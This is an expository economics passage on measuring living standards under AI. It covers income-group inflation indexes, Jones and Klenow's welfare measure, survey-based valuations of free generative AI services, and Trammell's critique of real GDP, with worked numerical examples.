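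Faster sources record actual purchases. Bank of America compares card spending by its customers in three income groups, and found that a gap opened only in mid-2025. The New York Fed, which tracks the retail purchases of 200,000 households, found that spending since 2020 had grown 36% for high-income households and 29% for low-income ones, before adjusting for inflation. Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics* (2026) reports that the Fed's researchers also warned that retail spending could be vulnerable to a fall in financial markets. It also cites a contrasting view from the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics, that the wealthiest households' share has been about 40% for 25 years. Card and shopping data leave out most rents and many large purchases, so they are useful for spotting a change of direction but not for measuring any group's share.

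### A price index for each tenth

Two households whose spending grows equally can fare very differently if one spends mostly on things that are getting more expensive. To account for this, BEA publishes a separate price index for each tenth of households and uses these indexes in its growth incidence curves.

In *Rethinking Inflation Heterogeneity*, Gindelsky and Martin (2025) calculate an inflation rate for each income tenth. They assign each household in BEA's income data the spending pattern of a similar household in the BLS survey, from the same income tenth and with the same status as owner or renter. This gives every tenth a budget divided among about 150 products. They then average the national price changes of those products, weighted by the tenth's budget shares.

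BEA averages in two ways, because people shift their spending as prices change. If *s*₀ is a product's share of the budget last year, *s*₁ its share this year, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ its prices, the two averages are

*L* = sum of *s*₀ × (*p*₁ / *p*₀)

*P* = 1 / [sum of *s*₁ × (*p*₀ / *p*₁)]

and the index is the square root of *L* × *P*, known as the Fisher index. BEA links the yearly changes into a chain.

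Suppose the price of digital services halves in a year and everything else goes up by 4%.

| | Household A | Household B |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services, share of last year's budget | 10% | 2% |
| Digital services, share of this year's budget | 6% | 1% |
| *L* | −1.4% | +2.9% |
| *P* | −2.3% | +2.9% |
| Fisher index | −1.9% | +2.9% |

If both households spend the same number of dollars as last year, A can buy about 2% more and B about 3% less.

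Inflation has differed little between income groups. From 2000 to 2023, prices rose by 2.28% a year for the poorest fifth of US households and 2.21% for the richest fifth. The consumer price index (CPI), which mainly covers what people pay out of their own pockets, gives 2.76% and 2.47%. Over the 23 years, the poorest fifth's cost of living rose about 1.6% relative to the richest fifth's by the first measure and about 6.7% by the CPI.

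From 2000 to 2012, inflation for the poorest tenth of households was about 0.3 percentage points a year higher than for the richest tenth, mainly because of energy, food and housing. From 2012 to 2023 the gap closed and reversed slightly. The published version of *Rethinking inflation inequality* (Gindelsky and Martin, 2026) attributes this to rising prices of financial services, which mostly affect richer households. When Gindelsky and Martin recalculated growth in real disposable income using price indexes for each income group, it was spread more evenly than earlier research had found.

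Financial services and insurance make up 11.0% of the richest fifth's spending and 4.5% of the poorest fifth's, and their prices rose 3.4% a year. The CPI leaves most of them out. Matching the index to the CPI's coverage lowers measured inflation by 0.25 percentage points for the richest fifth but only 0.08 for the poorest. This accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between the two measures of the inflation gap between these groups.

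So the finding depends on prices that are hard to observe. Banks charge for many services indirectly, by paying low interest, and statisticians have to estimate the charge. Fund managers often take a percentage of the assets they manage, so a boom in AI shares could raise the measured price of their work even if the service hasn't changed. BEA's index is the right one for adjusting incomes from the national accounts, because it covers the same spending. The CPI better reflects the prices households notice at the checkout.

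Both are also weakened by BEA's assumption that every group faces the same price change for a given product, because poorer households buy cheaper varieties. Suppose a cheap bag of coffee costs $2 and an expensive one $10, and each contains $1 of beans. If the price of beans rises by half and sellers pass on the increase, the cheap bag's price rises by 25% and the expensive one's by 5%.

Chen, Levell and O'Connell (2026), in *Measuring cost of living inequality during an inflation surge*, found in UK scanner data for 2021–2023 that the prices of lower-quality necessities rose fastest within narrow categories. *Cheapflation Cycles* concludes from US grocery purchases that official statistics understate the difference in inflation between low- and high-income households by 70% to 90%. If that held generally, an official gap of 0.1 percentage points would correspond to a real gap of between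 0.3 and 1 point. But groceries are only a small part of spending, and the effect reverses when costs fall.

Averages by income also hide most of the variation in inflation between households. *Look Within* (O’Flaherty, 2026) shows that most of this variation is within demographic groups. For example, a tenant near a new data center and a homeowner with a fixed-rate mortgage may have the same income but face very different inflation rates.

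### Why AI may cheapen some baskets more than others

AI should first lower the cost of work that people do on computers, such as accounting, legal drafting, financial advice and customer service. It does less to lower the cost of things that need land, energy or in-person work. Data centers also compete with households for electricity and construction workers. Care may become more expensive if wages elsewhere rise, since care homes and nurseries have to match those wages but can't serve many more people per worker. But if AI pushes office workers into looking for care jobs, care wages could fall, making care cheaper but leaving care workers worse off.

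Gindelsky and Martin's average budget shares for 2000–2023 give a sense of the possible effect. The price changes here are invented.

| Category | Price change | Share of poorest fifth's spending | Effect on its prices | Share of richest fifth's spending | Effect on its prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing and utilities | +5% | 20.0% | +1.0 | 17.3% | +0.9 |
| Health care | +5% | 18.6% | +0.9 | 11.4% | +0.6 |
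| Financial services and insurance | −20% | 4.5% | −0.9 | 11.0% | −2.2 |
| Everything else | 0 | 56.9% | 0 | 60.3% | 0 |
| Total | | | +1.0% | | −0.8% |

The poorest fifth's cost of living rises while the richest fifth's falls. Households in the poorest fifth don't pay all of that increase themselves, because the 18.6% includes care that Medicare and Medicaid pay for. If AI instead made diagnosis and routine medical care much cheaper, the poorest fifth would gain the most, because health care takes up a larger share of its budget.

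In the example economy, prices do not change on average. Suppose the nine households spend more of their budgets on rent, power and care, and that the prices they pay rise 5% between year 0 and year 5.

| | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 5, at each group's own prices | Real growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine households | 480 | 525 | 500 | 4% |
| Richest household | 300 | 335 | 360 | 20% |
| All | 780 | 860 | 860 | 10% |

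The 525 buys what 500 would have bought in year 0, so the nine households' real gain is 4%. For the total to stay at 860, the richest household's consumption has to be worth 360 at year-0 prices, which implies that its prices fell by about 7%. With separate price indexes, its consumption grows almost five times as fast as the others', whereas a single index for everybody makes it seem to grow only slightly faster, by 12% against 9%.

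The adjustment applies to income as well. At the prices they pay, the nine households' income in year 5 is 530, and its growth is 7% instead of 12%.

### Jones and Klenow's measure of welfare

People also care how long they live and how much they have to work. In *Beyond GDP? Welfare across Countries and Time* (2015), the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow combine consumption, leisure, inequality and life expectancy into one number.

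"Beyond GDP? Welfare across Countries and Time" considers a person who will live a whole life in some country without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, work long hours or few, or die young. It defines λ as the fraction of US consumption that would make a random life in the United States as good as a random life in, say, France. If λ is 0.9, living in France is as good as living in the United States with 10% less consumption at every age.

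A year of life gives the person a utility of

*u* = *ū* + ln *C* + *v*

where *C* is that year's consumption, ln is the natural logarithm, *v* is the value of leisure and *ū* is a constant that sets how much it is worth to be alive. Expected lifetime utility is the sum of *u* over all ages up to 100, with each age weighted by the chance of surviving to it and discounted by 1% a year.

Under some simplifying assumptions (no discounting, no growth, the same leisure for everyone, and consumption that follows a bell curve in logarithms), the comparison with the United States becomes

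ln λ = [(*e* − *e*ᵤₛ) / *e*ᵤₛ] × (*ū* + ln *c* + *v* − ½σ²)  (life expectancy)

  + ln *c* − ln *c*ᵤₛ  (consumption)

  + *v* − *v*ᵤₛ  (leisure)

  − ½(σ² − σ²ᵤₛ)  (inequality)

Here *e* is life expectancy at birth, *c* is average consumption, including what the government provides, and σ is the standard deviation of log consumption, which is larger when consumption is more unequal. Jones and Klenow's choices imply *v* = −7.1 × (*h* / 5,840)², where *h* is yearly hours of work per person and 5,840 is the number of waking hours in a year. They measure consumption relative to a US average of 1 and set *ū* at 5 so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million in 2007 prices.

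In the mid-2000s, France's income per person was 67% of the US level and its consumption per person was about 60%. Life expectancy was 80.1 years in France and 77.4 in the United States, and people worked an average of 535 hours a year in France and 877 in the United States. Consumption was also more equal in France, where the standard deviation of log consumption was 0.422, compared with 0.538 in the United States.

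- Consumption: ln 0.60 = −0.51.
- Leisure: *v* is −0.06 in France and −0.16 in the United States, a difference of +0.10.
- Inequality: −½ × (0.178 − 0.289) = +0.06.
- Life expectancy: the French live 3.5% longer, and each year is worth 5 − 0.51 − 0.06 − 0.09 = 4.34, which gives +0.15.

These add up to −0.20, so λ is about 0.82. France looks like a country with 82% of US living standards instead of 60%.

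Jones and Klenow's full calculation replaces the simplifying assumptions with household survey data and gives 92%. Most of the difference comes from the more even spread of working hours in France, which the short formula leaves out. This adds 0.12 because very long hours are especially unpleasant in their model. Using the actual distribution of consumption also raises the inequality term to 0.10.

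Across the 13 countries with detailed data, λ and GDP per person have a correlation of 0.98, but the typical country's λ differs from its relative income by about 35%. The gap can be largest where investment is high. According to *Growth and well-being*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of the research, Singapore's income was 117% of the US level but its welfare was only 57%, mainly because it consumed less than half of its GDP. An AI investment boom would lower a country's λ relative to its income in the same way, and λ would understate the country's prospects if the investment later paid off.

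Much of the result depends on the measure's assumptions, including that everyone has the same preferences. The logarithm means that 10% more consumption is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one, so an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to somebody who consumes a tenth as much. Inequality matters only because the imagined person might turn out to be poor, so the measure leaves out other effects, such as the rich gaining control of the government. It covers length of life but not illness, and it ignores the environment, public safety and political freedom. It may also count some benefits twice, since consumption includes the food and health care that help people live longer.

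The formula's biggest problem for judging AI is how it treats leisure. It counts every hour without paid work as leisure, whether or not the person wanted it. The leisure term, *v*, is −0.83 for someone who works 2,000 hours a year and zero for someone with no job. The formula therefore treats a full-time worker who loses her job as better off unless her consumption falls by more than about 57%, so mass unemployment with modest benefits could count as progress. Studies of heavily automated economies should leave out the leisure term or count only reductions in working hours that people chose.

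Without that term, and with life expectancy unchanged, the calculation for the example economy uses each group's own prices and assumes that the nine households consume equal amounts. Their consumption grows by 4.2%, and the richest household's grows by 20%. The formula averages the logarithms of these changes across households, so the richest household's gain has only a tenth of the weight, and the result is 5.7%. By comparison, total consumption grows 10% and GDP grows 40%.

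At US levels of consumption and working hours, a year of life is worth about 4.7 in the formula. If AI-designed medicines extended lives by half a year, welfare would therefore rise by about 3%, more than half as much as it would from the five years of consumption growth.

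## Valuing free and new AI services

The nine households in the example consumed 4% more in year 5 than in year 0, measured at the prices they pay. Apart from a few estimates such as homeowners' rent, that figure covers only things that somebody bought. If the households also started using free chatbots to fill in tax forms or help with homework, they gained more than 4%, and the accounts don't show how much more.

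### What GDP records

Most people who use AI pay nothing for it. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, report that OpenAI's standard paid plan had about 15.5 million subscribers, less than 4% of an estimated 400 million weekly users. Subscriptions count toward GDP as household consumption, but free accounts add nothing to it. Knightley (2026), an economist at the bank ING, describes consumers' direct spending on AI subscriptions as limited.

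When people use AI at home for something they used to buy from a professional, GDP can fall. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* gives the example of a basic will, which costs $150 from a lawyer and perhaps $0.50 with AI. A family that switches has the same will, if the AI gets it right, but consumption is $149.50 lower. If the family spends the savings on a dinner out, consumption at current prices returns to its original level, even though the family now has a dinner as well as the will.

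Firms can also deliver the same service with less paid work. Suppose an accounting firm prepares 100 household tax returns, each taking six hours at $50 an hour, or $300 per return. With AI, each takes two hours. Real output then depends on which price statisticians use to adjust for inflation.

| | Sales | Real output, using the price of a return | Real output, using the price of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
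| Before AI | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| With AI, price stays at $300 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| With AI, price falls to $100 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |

The firm prepares 100 returns in every row. If it keeps its price, income moves from staff to owners. If statisticians track hourly rates, measured real output depends only on hours worked, and it falls by two-thirds whether or not the firm cuts its price. SemiAnalysis argues that the US price index for legal services behaves much like an index of lawyers' pay. The price index has risen about 4.6-fold since 1987, without adjusting for lawyers getting more done in an hour. AI could push it up further, because the simplest documents will disappear from the sample and leave the expensive ones.

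In another example, SemiAnalysis wrongly concludes that GDP falls by $9,990 when a company stops buying a $10,000 HR service and does the work itself with $10 of AI. The HR service was an intermediate input, so if the company's sales don't change, its profit rises by $9,990 and GDP stays the same. The conclusion would be right if the buyer were a household, or a public hospital whose output statisticians measure by its costs.

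Adding AI can also lower a company's measured productivity. DeLong points out in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* that to sell the same products, Amazon will need a language model, and the chips and programmers to run it, on top of its warehouses and trucks. Customers may find shopping easier, but the accounts show more inputs and the same output.

### Output-saving change

Economists usually think of new technology as a way to make more with the same workers and machines. Hulten and Nakamura (2017), in *Accounting for Growth in the Age of the Internet*, call this resource-saving change. A refinery that needs fewer workers per gallon is one example. They contrast it with output-saving change, which lets people live as well as before while buying less. Their example is a free app that steers drivers around traffic jams.

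Suppose a household spends 1,000 a month, including 200 on fuel. The app cuts the fuel it needs for the same trips by a tenth, and the household leaves the 20 it saves unspent. Measured consumption falls 2%, from 1,000 to 980, and the filling station's output falls too. Yet the household makes the same trips and arrives sooner, which it values at 30. To live as well without the app, it would need to spend 50 more than it does now.

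Hulten and Nakamura (2021), in *Expanded GDP for Welfare Measurement in the 21st Century*, turn this into a formula. If *V* is the amount people would need in place of the innovation, the rate of output-saving change is

θ = *V* / GDP,

and expanded GDP is (1 + θ) × GDP. Treating the household as a whole economy, θ is 50 / 980, or 5.1%, and the expanded figure is 1,030. It has risen 3% while the conventional one has fallen 2%. If the app took five years to spread, the 5.1% covers all five years and adds only about 1% to each year's growth.

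In 2017, the two economists wanted to report such gains next to GDP rather than inside it, because GDP measures resources used. That earlier approach seems better for AI, because a single expanded total would hide whether growth came from purchases or from estimates of the compensation people would need for giving up a service, which are much less certain.

### Asking people what they would give up

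Both versions of the theory need a value for *V*. Coyle and Poquiz list three ways to estimate it for a free service. Statisticians could use what the service costs to provide, but then the measured value of AI to its users would fall sharply whenever computing got cheaper. They could use the price of the paid version, but most free users have chosen not to pay it. Or they could ask people what the service is worth to them.

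Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, developed a measure that adds the benefits (the "B") people get from free and new services to GDP. They offer each person one randomly chosen sum of money to give up a service for a month, and the person accepts or refuses. This avoids asking people to name a figure, which they find difficult. The share who refuse each offer gives a demand curve.

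Collis has published such a curve for generative AI. The last column is the area under the curve up to each offer, with the points joined by straight lines.

| Offer for a month without AI | Share who keep AI | Area so far |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 55.9% | $0.8 |
| $3 | 50.6% | $1.8 |
| $7 | 46.5% | $3.8 |
| $20 | 42.1% | $9.5 |
| $55 | 28.4% | $21.9 |
| $150 | 27.5% | $48.4 |
| $400 | 12.2% | $98.1 |

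The area under the demand curve equals the average value per user, because someone who would accept no less than $100 to give up the service for a month adds to the curve at every price below $100. The area comes to $98, the average Collis uses. Multiplying it by 82.3 million US users and 12 months gives $97 billion for 2024. But the median user would accept only about $3. Half of the $98 comes from the part of the curve between $150 and $400, where there are only two data points.

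Brynjolfsson and colleagues include free services in growth by adding their value to GDP at current prices and then removing inflation as usual. Their main example is Facebook. They offered 2,885 American users between $1 and $1,000 to give up the site, honored the choice of one person in every 200, and checked online whether those who took the money stayed off it. The median user wanted $42.17 a month, or about $506 a year. For 202 million users, that is $102 billion, which raises 2017 GDP from $19.39 trillion to $19.49 trillion. Facebook didn't exist in 2003, so GDP for that year stays the same. Real growth between the two years rises from 28.8% to 29.5%, or by about 0.05 percentage points a year.

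Their second method gives a larger number, 0.11 points a year. It treats Facebook as a product whose price fell to zero from the level at which nobody would have wanted it, which they estimate at $2,152 a year in 2003 dollars. Users who would have paid some lower price gain that amount because they now pay nothing.

### Estimates for generative AI

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed estimates for AI. It uses surveys of 1,491 American AI users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026, all recruited through the online panel Prolific. The samples match the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. The question covered all AI tools together, and the offers in the 2026 survey ranged from $1 to $500.

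| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total value per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The paper also gives the 2025 median as $2.27, so the median's rise is less certain than the table suggests. Of the $56 billion increase in the total, about $31 billion came from higher values per user, $19 billion from new users, and $5 billion from the interaction of the two.

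The total value had reached $183 billion by July 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so all the growth since then came from new users. The total is about 0.5% of US GDP, and its rise over the year would add about 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth.

These are the best figures available, but the total depends heavily on how researchers treat the few people who value AI most. The 2026 study fits a smooth curve to the answers and cuts it off at $500. Given the median and average in the table, the curve falls so slowly that nearly half of the $124.50 average comes from the part between $200 and $500. Extending the curve to $1,000 would raise the average to about $200 and the total to about $280 billion, and with no limit the average would be infinite. The curve may also overstate how many users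 place a high value on AI, since it implies that about 18% would refuse $500, and only 12% did.

The researchers used the median for Facebook because extreme answers can distort an average. Applying the median to AI gives a total of about $16 billion for March 2026, a tenth of the published figure. If the high answers are sincere, the average is the right way to calculate a total, because a few people may gain a great deal. The median better describes a typical user, so an analyst should report both.

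The comparison with revenue also depends on this choice. The study compares its total with about $14 billion in worldwide consumer revenue in 2025 and concludes that consumers get most of the benefit. With the median, US users' gain is about equal to that revenue.

### Objections and replies

No one in the AI surveys actually had to give up AI. Hypothetical answers are often unreliable, and regular users have little reason to think hard about a month without AI if they know it won't happen. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the error is probably similar in each survey, so changes over time are more trustworthy than levels. This is reasonable for short periods, but it doesn't help anyone compare the total with GDP. An experiment with real payments, like the one done for Facebook, would be much better. Even honest answers would measure only the value of keeping one service, not living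 standards as a whole.

The estimate also depends on the length of the experiment. In an earlier hypothetical test, people wanted about ten times as much to give up Facebook for a year as for a month. If the same is true of AI, the March 2026 total falls from $172 billion to $144 billion. But the AI study suggests that people could lose more from a year without AI than from twelve separate months without it.

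A more basic worry is that the values can add up to more than people earn. More than a fifth of the Facebook sample refused $1,000 a month, and a person who gave similar answers about email, maps and search could easily exceed their whole income. Each answer can still make sense on its own, because income limits what people can pay for a service but not what they can ask for to give it up. The mistake is to add the answers together, since Hulten and Nakamura warn that separately estimated values equal the combined value only under very restrictive assumptions.

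Adding up separate valuations of services can overstate or understate their combined value. Suppose a smartphone is worth 100 a month to somebody, and 60 of that is for its map. The person would want 100 to give up the phone and 60 to give up the map, or 160 in total, but would lose only 100 in value without both. With substitutes, the sum is too low. A person with two similar chatbots might give up either one for almost nothing but want 50 to give up both. The AI surveys avoid this problem among AI tools by asking about all of them at once, but their result can't be reliably added to a separate estimate for search engines.

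**Habit and dependence.** People may demand a lot of money to give up something they can't stop using, and the surveys count this as a benefit. The amount they demand can also rise because alternatives have disappeared. Suppose a household values having its tax return done at 500 and used to pay an accountant 300, for a gain of 200. A free chatbot that does the job just as well raises the gain to 500. While accountants are still in business, the household would accept 300 to give up the chatbot, which equals the improvement. Once accountants have closed, it would want 500, although it is no better off than before they closed.

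Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the method already accounts for the time and data that users give up when they use free services, since a person who minds giving up data will accept less money to leave a service. But it accounts only for the drawbacks that people notice. The AI study leaves out addiction, the loss of expertise, and effects on anyone other than the user.

If the accountant loses her fee of 300 and finds no other work, her loss exactly offsets the household's gain of 300. A report that gives only the consumer surplus will miss her loss. Adding the surplus to GDP accounts for it, because GDP has already fallen by her fee.

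A final objection is that GDP has always missed such things. Byrne (2016) found considerable mismeasurement in information technology and free digital services, but no evidence that it had worsened since the early 2000s. If GDP misses as much each year as it used to, its growth rate is too low by the same amount in every period, and AI hasn't caused a new problem. GDP-B's developers accept that they can't go back and value the arrival of radio or television, so it is misleading to compare GDP-B growth today with ordinary GDP growth in the 1950s.

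### Adjusting prices for quality

Some of the gain from AI comes through paid services, as when a $20 subscription buys a much better model than it did last year. Statisticians usually adjust prices for such improvements by comparing identical products over time, or with hedonic methods, which estimate how much each feature adds to a product's price. Both approaches work best for products with stable, visible features, such as cars.

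Coyle and Poquiz expect these methods to work poorly for AI services, which change constantly and have many features that are hard to observe. Benchmark scores, which Korinek and McKelvey use in their price index for AI output, can supply only part of the missing information. Coyle and Poquiz suggest adding data on how people use and rate the services, but say official statisticians have done almost nothing on this so far. AI also makes it easier for sellers to charge each customer a different price. If an airline sets fares according to a customer's browsing history, there may be no typical price for an index to track.

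The problem is most serious in health, education and public services, where statisticians often measure output by the cost of producing it. Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients a year at a cost of 100, and 80 of them recover. AI then takes over the paperwork and helps with diagnosis. The hospital now treats the same number of patients at a cost of 90, and 84 recover.

| Way of measuring output | Before | After | Change |
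|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| Patients treated | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Patients who recover | 80 | 84 | +5% |

Coyle and Poquiz argue for measuring outcomes, as in the last row. But outcomes also depend on things other than the service. Recoveries would also rise if the patients were younger or less sick, and exam results depend partly on pupils' home lives. Statisticians would have to adjust for these differences, and their choices could easily change the result by more than the 5% that AI contributed. Publishing the number of patients treated along with the outcome would at least show how much of the growth comes from the adjustment.

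### Work at home and time

GDP already leaves out a large amount of unpaid work done at home, and professional work that moves into the home adds to it. SemiAnalysis cites an estimate by the UK's Office for National Statistics that household production equals 63% of GDP. BEA has tracked household production in a supplementary account for nearly 30 years, but only as a total. BEA (2026) has announced a working paper that breaks it down by type of service and matches the categories to comparable industries. This should show whether, for instance, paid tutoring is shrinking while teaching at home grows.

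Household accounts mostly value unpaid work by the hours people spend on it, usually at the wage of someone they could have hired. Under this method, the measured value of the work falls when AI saves time. If a family spends ten hours a month on paperwork and the wage is $20 an hour, the paperwork is valued at $200. If AI cuts the time to two hours, the value falls to $40, although the family does the same paperwork and gains eight free hours. Coyle and Poquiz therefore want measures of household productivity, and of the machines and software that do the work. A simple version would count the tasks completed and keep the value of each task fixed.

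Time-use surveys, in which people keep a diary of their day, could show how they used the eight hours. Coyle and Poquiz expect time use to be one of the areas where AI's benefits are most visible, but they find the surveys infrequent, not very detailed and poorly connected to production statistics. They suggest adding data from apps and devices, which would require agreements with technology companies and protection for users' privacy.

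Spending less time on a task doesn't always mean more free time. DeLong notes that if everybody writes three times as fast, everybody has three times as much to read. Somebody who spent less than three-quarters of their time writing and the rest reading ends up worse off. A diary that covers the whole day would include the extra reading time, which a survey about time saved on writing would miss.

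The value of an hour is also uncertain. A reviewer of the GDP-B paper suggested pricing the roughly 240 hours a year that the average user spends on Facebook at a wage of $20. This gives almost $970 billion, more than nine times the $102 billion from the choice experiment. Counting hours of use would work even worse for AI tools that save time, because a better tool would take less time and so appear to be worth less.

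### Who gets the surplus

Higher-income users in the March 2026 survey were somewhat less likely to accept an offer to give up AI, which means they valued it more. The difference halved and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how often people used AI, whether they used it for work and whether they had paid access. Income therefore seems to matter mainly through how people use AI.

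There is little evidence on how use and paid access vary by income. Of the users in the survey, 29% lived in households with incomes below $50,000 and 33% in households with $100,000 or more. The researchers set no quota for income, so these shares are a poor guide to the whole country. About a quarter of users had a paid subscription, including those whose employers paid, but the paper doesn't report how this share varies by income. It finds that paid access adds only about $2.90 a month to the median value, while regular use adds about $37 over infrequent use.

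If the dollar value is about the same for all users, it matters more to poorer ones. The average of $124.50 a month is about $1,500 a year, which is 6% of a $25,000 income and 1% of a $150,000 income. The median is about $140 a year, less than 1% of either income. The 44% of working-age adults who don't use AI, by the study's figures, get none of this value directly.

The surplus is far more concentrated among individual users than these averages suggest. On the fitted curve, the half of users who value AI least receive about 1% of the total, while the roughly one in four who would refuse $200 a month to give it up receive about 86%. If the curve is right, the total surplus can be large and growing while most users gain very little.

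### Free services in the example economy

Suppose the free AI services in the example did not exist in year 0, and a survey in year 5 finds they are worth 20 a year to the nine households, in the same prices as the 500 the households consume. Including the services raises the households' total to 520. Their gain from 480 in year 0 is then about 8% instead of 4%, and half of it depends on the survey's estimate.

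That half is much less certain than the other. If the 20 came from an average like the one in the AI study, it would vary a lot depending on how researchers treated the highest answers.

| How the survey's answers are used | Value of AI services | Nine households' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0 | 4% |
| Median | 1.8 | 5% |
| Average, counting values up to $500 a month | 20 | 8% |
| Average, counting values up to $1,000 a month | 32 | 11% |

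The effect on inequality depends on how much the richest household values the services. If it values them at 2.2, as each of the others does, its gain rises only from 20% to 21%, and the gap between the two groups narrows. If value is proportional to consumption, the services are worth 14.4 to the richest household, its gain rises to 25%, and the gap widens slightly. The US survey is closer to the first case, since income made little difference to how much people valued AI.

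## Inferring living standards from the value of a statistical life

*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) argues that there is no true figure for real consumption. Correcting prices for quality and valuing free services both assume that there is one, and that better data would bring statisticians closer to it. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI and Stanford, thinks real GDP could diverge from prosperity even if statisticians measured every price and quantity perfectly.

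### Why perfectly measured growth can mislead

Growth in real consumption is an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by how much people spend on each:

*g* = *s*₁*g*₁ + *s*₂*g*₂ + …

Here *s* is a good's share of spending and *g* with a number is the growth in its quantity. If a good accounts for 20% of spending and people consume 1% more of it, real consumption rises by 0.2%.

This average exactly tracks well-being if everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are homothetic, meaning the share of the budget spent on each good doesn't change with income. A family with ten times the income would buy ten times as much of everything. Real people don't behave this way. A starving person would take a loaf of bread over a crumb and a second of music, but almost anybody would take 100,000 crumbs and 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours) of music over 100,000 loaves.

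Trammell's example has two goods, food and string quartets, and the enjoyment people can get from each has an upper limit. Food grows 5% a year. After somebody invents the string quartet, performances grow 1% a year. For illustration, suppose that an amount *c* of either good gives enjoyment of *c* / (1 + *c*), which never reaches 1. A household has 10 units of food when quartets are invented, and it soon has 1 unit of music.

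| | Food | Quartets | Share of spending on quartets | Yearly growth in real consumption | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before quartets | 10 | 0 | 0% | 5.0% | 0.91 |
| Just after they arrive | 10 | 1 | 75% | 2.0% | 1.41 |
| 50 years later | 115 | 1.6 | 96% | 1.1% | 1.61 |
| 50 years later, without quartets | 115 | 0 | 0% | 5.0% | 0.99 |

The household is better off with quartets at every date, yet having them lowers growth from 5% toward 1%. It has so much food that more is worth very little, so it spends nearly all its money on quartets, which grow slowly.

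A perfect index would show real consumption rising when the quartets arrive, by about tenfold in this example. But the economy without quartets grows faster afterwards. Its measured consumption overtakes after about 65 years and keeps pulling further ahead, although its households are worse off.

Suppose the quartets disband in year 65. The household now has 24 times as much food as it started with and has lost nothing it had then, but the index stands about 95% below its starting level. Losing the quartets lowers the index by far more than their arrival raised it, because by then almost all of the household's spending goes to them. The size of these jumps depends on the formula for enjoyment, but the total depends on the route as well as the start and the end whenever preferences aren't homothetic, unless technology happens to develop in a convenient way. Specialists in price indexes have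 known this since at least the 1970s.

Better data would improve the growth rates that go into the average, but the weights would still depend on the order in which goods appeared. GDP-B surveys can capture what people gain from a new or free good, and quality adjustment can change measured growth a great deal. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) describes a study in which two MIT economists used AI to read nearly a century of Sears catalogs. They found that Americans' real consumption of goods grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, compared with 10.3-fold using existing price indexes.

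### Comparing countries and comparing futures

GDP per person is closely correlated with broader measures of welfare across countries, as Jones and Klenow found with their index. One might not expect this if GDP were so unreliable. Trammell accepts the correlation and explains it with another hypothetical world.

People in this world invent goods one after another. Food grows at 5% a year, string quartets at half that rate, haircuts at a third of it, and so on. Each new good makes people better off, but with *n* goods, long-run growth is only 5/*n* percent. A future with five goods is better than a future with one, even though it grows at 1% a year instead of 5%.

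GDP is a good guide to well-being in every comparison that economists can make with actual data. At any one date, all countries choose from the same list of goods, and those with higher GDP can afford more of each. A bad harvest lowers both GDP and well-being, and over a century both rise. But we can't use these correlations to judge whether people should prefer a future with 5% growth to one with 1%, because nobody has data from futures that didn't happen. Trammell thinks that when comparing two possible paths to 2046, we should often hope for the one with slower growth.

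Output of some new goods, such as semiconductors, has grown much faster than output of old ones, so it may seem contrived to assume that new goods always grow more slowly. But Trammell gives two reasons why variety could slow growth. Researchers who work on more products make less progress on each. And when producers improve mainly through practice, it may take longer to increase output of something still at the prototype stage. He also points out that spending moves away from whatever becomes abundant. Anyone can now read the Canterbury Tales for free, and readers spend their money on new books instead. In one of his models, every good eventually becomes free and the measured growth rate never changes.

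The same mechanism makes growth after full automation hard to predict. If robots can build everything, including more robots, the economy can grow at the rate *s* × *A*, where *A* is the number of robots each robot can build in a year and *s* is the share of their capacity used to build more robots. If *A* is 2 and *s* is one half, the number of robots doubles every year. Trammell thinks much faster growth is physically possible, since some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. But he gives about even odds that GDP growth will peak at no more than ten times its current rate. He sees a one-in-three chance of a permanent bottleneck, for example because people still want human company or unspoiled beaches. Even without a bottleneck, robots might create so many new, slower-growing goods that average growth stays low.

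These odds are guesses, as he acknowledges. His reasoning about the index is sound, but how often fast growth and prosperity would diverge depends on which futures are likely, and he deliberately gives no probabilities for those. His examples therefore show that AI could greatly improve life without a surge in GDP, or the reverse, but not that either outcome is typical. Measures that start from real consumption, including Jones and Klenow's index, have the same weakness.

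### From the price of risk to the value of life

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, propose a measure that needs no list of goods. They start from the value of a statistical life (VSL), the money people trade for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one death. If workers need an extra $1,000 a year to accept a job that kills one more worker in 10,000 each year, the VSL is $10 million.

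Suppose a woman's remaining life is worth 1,000 units of utility to her, compared with death, and one more dollar to spend is worth 0.0001 units. Cutting her risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000 is worth 0.1 units, so she would pay $1,000 for it. Her VSL is $10 million, or 1,000 divided by 0.0001. In general,

VSL = *W* / *m*,

where *W* is lifetime utility and *m* is the utility of one more dollar of spending. Lifetime utility is therefore the VSL times *m*.

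Nobody can observe *m*, but people's saving reveals how fast it changes. Suppose she can earn 2% interest and discounts the future by 1% a year, a rate known as time preference. A dollar saved becomes $1.02 next year, which she counts as roughly $1.01 today. If a dollar were worth as much to her next year as now, she would save more. She is content with her saving only if each dollar will be worth about 1% less to her next year. So *m* falls each year by the interest rate minus the rate of time preference, and

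growth of *W* = growth of the VSL + time preference − interest rate.

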